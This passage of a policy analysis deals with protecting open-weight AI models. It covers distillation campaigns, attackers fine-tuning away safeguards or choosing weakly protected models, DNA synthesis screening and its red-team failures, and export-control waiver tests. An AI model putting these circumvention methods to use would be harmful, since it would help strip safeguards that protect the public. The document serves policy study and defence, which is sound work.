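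u + s × (t − u)

If an unprotected model at u = 80 closes a share s = 0.4 of the gap to a closed model at t = 100, it reaches 88. If the closed developer improves its model to 120, the same unprotected model can reach 96, even if no open-weight developer releases anything new. If the most capable open-weight model is hardened and at 100, its protection would then block only attacks that require a level between 96 and 100. The share of 0.4 comes from a single experiment and will differ between subjects, but any positive share means progress in closed models can weaken the protection that open developers provide.

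A hardened open model can also be a teacher, because tamper resistance makes its weights hard to retrain but does not stop anyone from running the model and saving its answers. If its training data contained no dangerous virology, distillation cannot pass that knowledge on, but it could still improve the reasoning of an unprotected model that already has the knowledge. The developer of a downloaded model cannot see that anyone is using it as a teacher, while the owner of a closed model can at least close a suspicious account.

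### Detecting distillation and limiting it

Anthropic trains classifiers to detect distillation campaigns, shares technical indicators with other developers and cloud providers, and has tightened identity checks for the kinds of account that campaigns exploited most. The American agencies recommend further steps when a provider suspects a campaign, such as varying its answers, limiting the depth of the model's reasoning, or sending the requests to a weaker model without telling the customer.

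These measures will also affect some honest customers. If 1,000 of a provider's million accounts belong to a distillation campaign, and its detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others, it flags 900 accounts correctly and 999 incorrectly. More than half of the accounts that receive worse answers then belong to honest customers, who may not find out because the provider doesn't tell them. A provider could reserve the harshest measures for confirmed cases, but it would then catch fewer campaigns.

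The measures seem to slow developers down. One person familiar with Z.AI told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards were part of the reason the company missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters. New American limits on overseas computing threatened to delay it further. Such delays give defenders more time before a comparable unprotected model appears.

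As Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to use, Moonshot switched to distilling Google's and Meta's models, according to a person familiar with its operations. Distillers can choose among teacher models much as attackers choose among models, so a capable but poorly protected teacher limits what the defences on the others can achieve.

### The government's response

In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, accused foreign organisations based mainly in China of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he said these campaigns produce models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. He also said the campaigns can remove guardrails, though the ones he mentioned keep answers "ideologically neutral and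 truth-seeking" rather than prevent attacks. PC Gamer reports that the Chinese embassy called the accusations "pure slander" and that the White House planned to share information with American AI companies and help them coordinate.

American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to Reuters, the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments. Chinese policy encourages distillation to put cheaper AI into factories, but does not tell companies to use American models as teachers.

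When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July, he also mentioned the Entity List, according to Reuters. American companies need a licence to send goods, software or technology to a listed company, and the government usually denies it. An interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek in 2025, but the government held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to Zawya's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in June that existing export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation itself. Listing a developer could make its next model slower and more expensive to build, but would leave the weights it has already published in circulation.

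### Permission and protection

The July letter supporting open weights, as quoted by Willison, defended distillation as part of "a long tradition of learning from, building upon, and improving existing technologies". Anthropic, which did not sign, also calls distillation legitimate and says leading developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. OpenAI signed the letter and has accused people associated with Moonshot of extracting its models' reasoning. The companies disagree less about the technique than about who may use whose outputs and what the government should do when someone takes them without permission.

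A startup could pay for a closed model's answers under a contract that allows distillation, train a capable open model on them and publish it without safeguards. That model would be as useful to an attacker as one built from fraudulent accounts. Laws against theft would not apply to the startup, but a rule requiring tests of every sufficiently capable model before release would, however the startup got its training data. Developers selling their outputs could also make safeguards a condition of the contract. That condition would cover the customer's own release, but not a stranger who downloads the released model and trains another on its outputs.

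## DNA synthesis screening as a test of voluntary adoption

Companies that make DNA to order from a customer's genetic sequence have dealt with a similar problem for about twenty years. A laboratory might use the DNA to develop a vaccine, but someone with the right skills could use it to build a dangerous virus. If the company checks the sequence and the customer and refuses the order, the customer can try another company. Gammack, whose own company makes synthetic DNA, warns in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that "one provider’s failure can undermine everyone else’s work". The industry began working on this weakest-link problem long before any government attached money or penalties to screening.

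### How competitors agreed to screen

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces DNA synthesis screening to 2002, when scientists in New York State made infectious poliovirus from synthetic genetic material, without starting from live virus. A few companies began comparing orders with the sequences of regulated pathogens. In June 2006 a Guardian reporter used an invented company name and a London home address to order a short, harmless piece of the smallpox genome, and the story embarrassed the industry.

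That summer seven companies formed a consortium to agree on common practices. They wanted to prevent misuse and to have a say in regulation. A 2004 American law had made synthesising smallpox virus a crime punishable by 25 years to life in prison, and it defined the virus so broadly that manufacturers feared a routine order could make them accomplices. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

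Five German companies formed a separate group in 2007 and drafted a code of conduct under which human experts would review suspicious orders, which was expensive. In 2009 GeneArt and DNA2.0, two of the largest manufacturers, proposed a faster and cheaper automated check against a list of worrying sequences, with no human analysis. The journal Nature called the dispute a "standards war". Critics said the automated check was weaker than what many companies already did, and its backers had withdrawn it by September. On 19 November 2009 GeneArt and DNA2.0 joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol was very similar to the German code.

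These companies did not adopt the cheapest standard, even though no law prohibited it. Customers and officials could identify each company, and all the companies expected regulation if something went wrong, so the savings from a weak standard probably didn't seem worth the risk.

Members of the IGSC compare every order with databases of known sequences, have an expert review any match to a pathogen or toxin, check who the customer is, and keep records for eight years. They refuse suspicious orders and report them. Since 2017 they have committed to supplying DNA from regulated pathogens only to laboratories that can show they are doing legitimate research.

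### What the consortium covers

In 2009 the trade magazine GEN reported that the consortium's five founders made 80% of all synthesised genes. A later SynBioBeta description puts the consortium's share at about 80% of world capacity, and EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) counts 23 members. If both shares are right, the consortium more than quadrupled its membership without covering more of the market, but it is more likely that nobody has measured the share carefully.

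Adoption looks much worse when measured by the number of companies. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers have screening that outsiders can identify, though some may screen without advertising it. The consortium's 23 members would be about 3% of 700 providers. This is consistent with their 80% market share if hundreds of small companies share the remaining fifth. The 80% figure indicates how often an ordinary order is screened, but a determined buyer cares about the companies outside the consortium.

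Many of the providers that don't screen are in poorer countries, where, according to Zakaria and colleagues, governments often haven't considered screening. The price of software can't be the main obstacle, because two free screening tools exist. One is open source, and the other compares orders in encrypted form so that customers don't have to reveal their designs. Earlier in this debate, it seemed that one AI developer could lower the next one's costs by sharing its methods. But the DNA industry has had free tools for several years, and many companies still haven't visibly adopted them.

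The IGSC's membership is more encouraging evidence that a voluntary standard can spread across borders. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) notes that two major Chinese providers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, take part in the IGSC and attest that they screen, although China has no national screening policy. Large companies in a rival country therefore accepted, without a treaty, a standard led by American companies. However, the standard relies mostly on companies' promises to screen. According to EBRC, a company must demonstrate its screening when it joins, but no later test is required.

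### The orders for 1918 influenza

Kevin Esvelt's team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran an outside test of DNA synthesis screening, which Esvelt (2024) described to the US Senate in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*. With the FBI's prior approval, the team ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed over 50 million people, from 38 companies. Thirty-six of the companies shipped DNA, and together the fragments covered what someone would need to recreate the virus.

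According to a news account on the University of Nebraska Medical Center's site, the researchers had lightly disguised the orders and concluded that nearly all the screening in use in October 2023 had failed to reject them. Esvelt adds in *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that companies that check their customers' orders also filled the disguised ones.

Individual companies failed to recognise a fragment of a notorious virus, a problem that better software and regular testing could fix. They also couldn't see what the others were supplying, which no company could fix alone. In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed a clearinghouse that would look for related orders at different suppliers. Nineteen years later, the companies in the test still had no way to compare their orders.

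Someone who has the DNA must still turn it into a virus. Esvelt told the Senate that thousands of people have the skills to do this, while Epstein and colleagues cite specialists who think that unwritten laboratory know-how still stops most novices. The test is more conclusive about adoption. Companies with about 80% of the market screened orders, but only 2 of 38 companies, about 5%, refused the team's orders. The two figures come from different samples, and the team designed its orders to evade screening, though an attacker would do the same. Outside tests of hardened models found a similar gap between what developers claimed and what their safeguards withstood.

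Manufacturers no longer argue that the voluntary system is enough. Gammack calls it an "honor system" and writes that responsible companies across the industry want national standards, oversight and real consequences for companies that ignore them.

### Who pays for screening

A company that screens pays for software and expert reviewers, delivers some orders late and turns others down. Screening protects everyone, including competitors that skip the checks, and Gammack writes that those competitors may win the order. Epstein and colleagues point out that a screening company also benefits, because it avoids the liability of selling to the rare customer with bad intentions, but a non-screening company in a country with weak enforcement may not worry much about that.

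Screening becomes a greater burden as DNA synthesis gets cheaper, according to IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*. If checking an average order costs $10 in software and staff time, that is 5% of a $200 order, but 20% of the same order once its price has fallen to $50. Filtering training data is cheap for AI developers by comparison.

Companies that already screen have good commercial reasons to want a rule for everyone. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that mandatory screening would give these companies an advantage over those that refuse to comply and so lose access to the largest market. Mehta and Hopkins warn that big companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

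### Tying research money to screening

A rule that buyers must use suppliers that screen takes some customers away from suppliers that don't. A federal advisory board recommended such a rule for American research money in 2006, but the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) instead issued voluntary guidance in October 2010, which some in the industry considered less strict than their own practice. A 2015 study by the J. Craig Venter Institute found that most companies complied anyway, and repeated the case for tying federal funds to compliance. In 2023 HHS replaced the guidance with a broader version that also addresses customers and the makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory (ASPR, *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*).

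The purchase condition came in April 2024, when the White House science office (OSTP) published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), as President Biden's executive order on AI had asked. Anyone receiving federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from companies that followed the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

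*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* reports that, under the US screening framework, suppliers were to screen sequences of 200 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) from 26 April 2025, and sequences of 50 or more from October 2026. On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first date, President Trump signed an order telling the White House science office to revise or replace the screening framework within 90 days. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

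*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, describes a much tougher condition. Suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also run mock attacks on suppliers and software, which fills the gap that the MIT test exposed. A researcher who buys elsewhere can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

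A simple calculation shows which suppliers would respond. Let m be a supplier's profit as a share of sales before it pays for screening, k the cost of screening as a share of sales, and g the share of its sales that goes to federally funded customers. If it screens, it earns m − k. If it doesn't, it loses those customers and earns (1 − g) × m. Screening pays when

g > k ÷ m

If a supplier's profit is 20% of sales and screening costs 3% of sales, the supplier gains by screening when more than 15% of its sales depend on federal money. If falling DNA prices push the cost of screening to 10% of sales, that threshold rises to 50%. A supplier with only private customers (g = 0) never gains by screening, a point NTI also makes.

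Mehta and Hopkins cite an estimate that the federal government funds 75% of US life-science research, and put the US share of world synthetic DNA purchases at 30–40%. Multiplying the two puts federally funded purchases at 23–30% of the world total at most, and probably less, because drug companies buy a lot of DNA with their own money. Mehta and Hopkins think rules for the whole American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, since foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell there. That would be true if suppliers that had to screen some customers screened all of them, but NTI notes that the new policy doesn't require this.

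*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in Science, quotes biologists who mostly welcome the policy but see gaps in it. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST has the money to carry it out. Esvelt thinks some of the wording is vague and hopes that suppliers will extend the checks to all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rules don't cover benchtop machines already in laboratories, because the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy them back.

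### Rules for every supplier

The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026, would remove the dependence on federal money. It would direct the Commerce Department to require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). A House bill followed on 31 August and was referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in 2027. California and New York have their own bills, though Gammack warns that buyers could easily route orders around a patchwork of state rules.

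The bills have unusual support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces an open letter signed by leaders of American DNA manufacturers and by the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. The AI companies have an interest in a check that works whichever model an attacker used, and another industry pays for it.

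| Place | Measure | Binding on private buyers or sellers? |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance, October 2024 | No |
| European Union | Proposed biotechnology act, December 2025 | Yes, with fines of up to 5% of yearly global revenue; adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Yes, but stalled over its rules on genetically modified organisms |
| United States | Federal purchase condition, November 2026 | Only if they take federal research money |

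None of the binding foreign measures that Mehta and Hopkins compiled was in force by the autumn of 2026, twenty years after the first consortium formed. Voluntary adoption gave legislators a working standard to copy and an industry willing to accept it, but it did not bring in the small companies or check the large ones.

### Where model weights differ

The history is a generous test for open-weight AI, because DNA suppliers have several advantages that AI developers lack.

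| | DNA made to order | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a user | The company can refuse before each shipment | Nobody can refuse once the weights are public |
| Records | The company keeps the customer's identity and order | The developer can't see who uses a copy, or for what |
| Another copy | Takes materials, equipment and delivery | Costs almost nothing |
| Improved checks | Apply to every later order | Apply only to later models |
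| A company that adopts late | Stops being an unscreened source | Its earlier releases stay available |
| Doing without a supplier | Buy a benchtop machine | Train or distill a model |

Records of refused orders can make it risky for a buyer to try another provider. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out goals for 2030 on behalf of the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio. More than 80% of providers should screen orders, 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and a bad actor should not be able to tell easily which providers might let an order through. Suppose that 80% of providers screen and 90% of those catch dangerous orders. A dangerous order sent to a random provider then has a 72% chance of being caught. If half of refusals lead to an investigation that stops the buyer, and the buyer otherwise tries again, the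 buyer eventually succeeds about 44% of the time. If only 40% of providers screened, the figure would be 78%. If refusals had no consequences, a buyer who kept trying would eventually succeed, however many providers screened.

Partial adoption of DNA synthesis screening protects people in proportion to its extent, as long as trying to buy dangerous DNA is risky and buyers can't identify the weak suppliers. Neither condition holds for open-weight models, because anyone can download ten of them and see which ones comply with harmful requests, without leaving a trace with any developer. Rules that require researchers to buy from certified suppliers also weaken the second condition for DNA, because telling researchers which suppliers are certified tells everyone else too. Some uncertainty remains, since a supplier without a certificate may still screen orders.

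A DNA company can also sell a sequence to a vaccine laboratory that proves its identity and refuse the same sequence to a stranger, so screening adds some time and paperwork for honest researchers. Hardened weights are the same for everyone who downloads them. If a developer filters out dangerous virology, the vaccine laboratory loses it too, unless the developer runs a separate service for researchers it has checked.

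Benchtop DNA synthesisers let people make DNA without a supplier, much as cheaper training lets them make models without one. The new American policy requires new synthesisers to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under NIST-approved conditions. The closest equivalent in AI is the proposal to build rule-enforcing hardware into chips. Neither measure would stop the machines people already own from working. Synthesisers are specialised devices from a small industry, whereas the graphics processors that can fine-tune a model also run video games and scientific simulations. It is therefore harder for a chip manufacturer to recognise a prohibited job than for a synthesiser to check a sequence against a list.

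AI policy could copy the precedent's purchase conditions more directly than its other parts. The government could require researchers and contractors who spend federal money to use only open-weight models that pass a test after tampering. The condition g > k ÷ m would still apply, but the paying customers would be different. People download weights for free, so a developer would lose only the federally funded part of its income from hosting, support and paid access. For Moonshot or Z.AI, which earn little from the American government, g would be close to zero. The requirement would mainly influence American developers of open models, such as Nvidia, IBM and Microsoft, and companies that host other developers' models. Hosts could drop an unprotected model, which would cost its developer some revenue.

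## Export controls and the question of foreign availability

An export control can stop a country's own companies from selling a product abroad, but not foreign companies from selling the same thing. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, observed in 1979 that when one country applies a control alone, a purchaser "can simply shift" to a foreign supplier of comparable products. Under the doctrine of foreign availability, such a control has lost its purpose because it costs domestic companies sales without keeping the product from anyone. The same reasoning could excuse an AI developer from a duty to make its models tamper-resistant whenever someone abroad has released a comparable model without such protection.

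### The legal test

Until the early 1970s, American law let the government control an export even if other countries sold the same goods, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1988). Congress amended the law in 1977 to limit controls on goods available abroad, and kept that limit in the Export Administration Act of 1979. Section 4(c) of the Act, reproduced on Justia, bars the president from controlling an export if foreign sources supply goods of comparable quality without restriction and in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. The president can make an exception for national security.

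The Act lapsed in 1994, but President Clinton kept its regulations in force under emergency powers, and the detailed test was still on the books in May 2026 as Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* lists four conditions:

- **Available in fact.** The country in question makes the item or can get it from a third country.
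- **Non-US source.** The supplier is outside American jurisdiction.
- **Sufficient quantity.** For a country that the control targets, there is enough to meet its military needs, so American exports would add nothing significant.
- **Comparable quality.** The item matches the controlled one in function, technological approach, performance, service life and anything else relevant to the reason for the control.

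A company or trade association can ask the bureau, part of the Commerce Department, to investigate. The applicant has to supply evidence such as catalogues, sales receipts or eyewitness reports, and the department then has four months to decide. If all four conditions hold, the department normally has to lift the control. The president can override the finding for six months, or up to 18 if talks are progressing. The government must use that time to negotiate with the countries that supply the item, and the control ends if the talks fail.

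### How often the test has changed a control

Foreign availability has rarely led the United States to lift an export control. By July 1987 the Commerce Department had begun 35 assessments and finished nine, according to GAO (1987). It lifted controls in two of the nine cases, on saws for cutting silicon wafers and on a type of infrared detector. In three cases it decided that its existing rules already required no licence, and in four it found no foreign availability. The nine cases took 16 months on average, although Congress had envisaged 90 days. Evidence was hard to get, and the department was reluctant to publish a finding that the Defense Department opposed. GAO also told Congress that few companies had asked for a determination.

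A foreign availability assessment that began in 2014 was the first in more than 20 years, according to Electronic Design's *SEMI wins semiconductor etch equipment export control ruling* (2015). It covered plasma etching machines, which carve circuit patterns into silicon. SEMI, the chip equipment industry's trade association, argued that a Chinese company already made comparable machines, and the company helped to prove it. American officials visited a Chinese manufacturer and a chip factory that used a Chinese machine. In February 2015 the Commerce Department announced in the Federal Register (2015) that all four conditions for foreign availability were met. The United States removed the control from its list in September 2016, 26 months after SEMI's request.

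Export controls on etching equipment partly returned seven years later. The October 2023 rules covered a variety of etching systems, according to Orrick's *U.S. Expands China-Related Export Controls Regarding Semiconductors and Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). The newly listed equipment is used almost entirely for advanced chips, according to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie. The two decisions are compatible, because a Chinese machine that met the old specification was not necessarily a substitute for the best American one. But a finding about "etching machines" would have misled anyone who took it to cover every generation of them.

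### Encryption in the 1990s

The best-known dispute over foreign availability concerned encryption software. The US government restricted exports of strong encryption because it wanted to read foreign communications. American software companies replied that foreign customers could buy strong encryption elsewhere.

Trusted Information Systems, a security company, began counting foreign encryption products in 1993 and presented its results to two congressional subcommittees. By December 1997 it had found 656 products from 29 countries. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, raised the count to 805 products from 35 countries and judged their average quality comparable to that of American products. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned for looser controls, paid for part of the work.

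The industry argued that the controls were futile and also drove customers to foreign competitors. Hoffman and colleagues quote a presidential advisory subcommittee that called the damage to American companies "palpable" and gave the example of Brokat, a German company that offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in American web browsers. Within about four years, Brokat had half of the European internet banking market.

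However, not all of the 805 foreign products were real substitutes. At least 167, about a fifth, used algorithms that the researchers classed as strong. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency had found that some foreign products could be less secure than their labels claimed. Customers couldn't tell and sometimes chose them, so American companies lost sales even to products that weren't comparable.

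President Clinton rejected the foreign availability argument in November 1996. The White House's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996) stated that exports could harm national security even where comparable products existed abroad, and that officials could not debate the facts in public or in court without exposing classified information. Under the order, the foreign availability rules no longer applied to encryption, though the Commerce Secretary could choose to consider foreign products. The order did not explain how the harm would arise. A plausible explanation is that encryption built into popular American software would reach millions of people who would never have looked for a foreign product. The same reasoning supports making a popular AI model tamper-resistant even when unprotected models exist.

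The government lifted most of the controls in January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to export encryption of any strength to private customers almost everywhere, generally after a technical review. Anyone could publish encryption source code online if they charged no licensing fee and told the government where it was. Foreign competition was one of several pressures. Congress had considered bills to loosen the controls, and courts were hearing free-speech challenges to them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The surveys probably helped, but the legal test had no direct effect because Clinton had exempted encryption from it.

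A later encryption dispute more closely resembles a duty to harden models, because it was about how companies design their products. In 2016 some officials wanted American companies to give police a way to read encrypted data. The Intercept's *New Survey Suggests U.S. Encryption Ban Would Just Send Market Overseas* (2016) describes a survey by Bruce Schneier and two colleagues that found 865 encryption products, 546 of them foreign. Schneier argued that criminals would switch to the foreign products and that innocent users would suffer most. An attacker can switch AI models in the same way, but filtering dangerous virology out of a model's training data takes little from most of its users, whereas a police backdoor would make everyone's data less secure.

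### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the Biden administration applied export controls to model weights for the first time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, mainly concerned chips. It also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The rule also covered some closed models made abroad with American technology.

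The rule did not cover published open weights, because American export regulations do not apply to published software and technology, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains. A developer would therefore have needed a licence to send a very large model to one foreign laboratory, but not to publish the same model for everyone.

Exempting open weights that were already public made sense, since no licence could keep them from anyone. Their availability also limits what a control on closed weights can achieve. If the best open model scores 70 on some dangerous task, requiring a licence for a closed model that scores 68 withholds almost nothing. A threshold that rose with the strongest open model would adjust for this automatically, without a petition or a 16-month assessment. A threshold set at a fixed number of training operations can't, because training keeps getting more efficient.

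On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the government announced that it was rescinding it, so nobody found out how the rule would have worked. The government said the rule would have stifled American innovation. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* notes that officials promised a replacement but gave no date.

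### A test for waiving a hardening duty

Suppose a government requires developers to harden capable open-weight models, and a developer asks for a waiver because an equally capable model without that protection already exists abroad. The four conditions apply fairly directly to this request.

| Condition | What the developer would have to show |
|---|---|
| Available in fact | Anyone can download the foreign model's weights today. A planned release or a hosted service doesn't count. |
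| Outside source | The foreign developer is beyond the reach of the law. |
| Sufficient quantity | The attackers the duty targets can get the hardware to run the foreign model. Copies of the weights are free. |
| Comparable quality | With its safeguards removed and after fine-tuning, the foreign model is good enough for the same dangerous task. |

Regulators would need to apply the foreign availability test separately to each dangerous capability. Suppose a hypothetical company, Alder, wants to publish a new model, and the law requires that recovering hacking or pathogen skills from it cost an attacker at least $100,000. Alder points to Birch, a foreign model that came out three weeks ago and costs $200 to crack. Evaluators test fine-tuned copies of both models with the safeguards removed.

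| Capability | Level an attack requires | Alder | Birch | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 60 | 72 | 70 | Waive |
| Pathogen biology | 55 | 66 | 48 | Keep the duty |

An attacker can already get the necessary hacking skill for $200, so removing it from Alder would protect almost nobody. Alder is good enough at biology for the attack, while Birch isn't. Alder's developer should therefore filter the model's biology data but can leave its hacking skills in. Leaving them in would be a mistake if another attack required a hacking level of 71, because only Alder could supply it.

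Regulators can never be certain that two models are equivalent. Let p be the probability that they are, H the cost of hardening, and D the expected harm from a waiver if they are not. A waiver saves H and risks (1 − p) × D, so it is worthwhile when

p > 1 − H ÷ D

If hardening costs $5 million and a mistaken waiver would cause $100 million of harm, regulators need to be 95% sure that a waiver isn't a mistake before granting it. If the safeguard is a data filter that costs $60,000, they need to be 99.94% sure, and granting a waiver makes little sense. This calculation understates the case for caution, because a government can grant a waiver later but can't withdraw one after the developer has published the weights.

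The etching machine decision came nearly seven months after SEMI's request. A delay that long would be a serious practical problem for open models, because new ones appear every few weeks. Regulators could test the leading unprotected models in advance and keep the scores ready. But attackers could use a public list of scores to choose which unprotected model to download, so regulators would have to share the scores with developers in confidence.

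### What the test gets wrong

The foreign availability test avoids burdens that protect nobody, but it also lets the least careful foreign supplier determine part of a country's policy. Counting slightly weaker foreign models as comparable makes this worse. Suppose two countries both require hardening but waive it when a comparable foreign model exists, and both count a model as comparable if it scores up to four points lower on capability. If an unprotected model scoring 60 exists in one country, a developer in the other can release an unprotected model scoring 64. That justifies one scoring 68 in the first country, and after five such releases the unprotected level reaches 80. Judging releases by marginal risk allows the same creep. The safer rule is to require that the foreign model be at least as capable as the new one, which would have prevented the unprotected release at 64.

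If officials apply the test loosely, they can also overlook delay. Developers will often argue that an equal foreign model is coming soon. Part 768 requires the foreign item to be available now, and a safeguard test should require the same, so that defenders keep the time before that model arrives.

Waivers also make it harder for a government to persuade other countries to bind their developers, because it has just excused its own. The presidential override in Part 768 is meant to avoid this problem by keeping the control in place while the government negotiates. Its 18-month limit would cover about three open-weight releases from a developer on a six-month cycle. Developers that harden their models could lose customers for as long as the talks continue, so the override is better suited to safeguards that place little burden on developers.

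### Controls that several states agree on

Governments can reduce foreign availability by agreeing on a common list of controlled items. From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated controls on sales to the Soviet bloc through CoCom, an informal committee of Japan and every NATO member except Iceland. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, had 41 members in 2016, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016). Members revise the list once a year by consensus, and each then puts the changes into its own law.

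If governments agree to require tamper resistance, only suppliers outside the agreement can undermine the control. Suppose five developers are beyond the reach of one country's tamper-resistance law, and each has an independent 30% chance of releasing a comparable unprotected model within a year. The chance that at least one does so is 83%. If an agreement brings in the governments of three of them and those developers comply, the chance falls to 51%. If only one developer remains outside, it is 30%.

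A tamper-resistance agreement without China would leave most of the problem unsolved. The etching control failed because of a supplier in China, which isn't a Wassenaar member, and most of the strongest open-weight models also come from China.

International agreements are also slow to change. Wassenaar dropped the etching control ten months after the American finding, and the United States took another nine months to change its own list. Even the United States, a member in good standing, had eased its licensing of etching machines before the other members agreed (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2015). For AI, governments could agree on which capabilities are dangerous and how to test for them, and let a technical body update the required scores between annual meetings.

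Export lists control who receives an item, but anyone can download an openly released model. An agreement on open-weight models would therefore have to cover publication itself, which China's draft export catalogue covers but American export rules do not.
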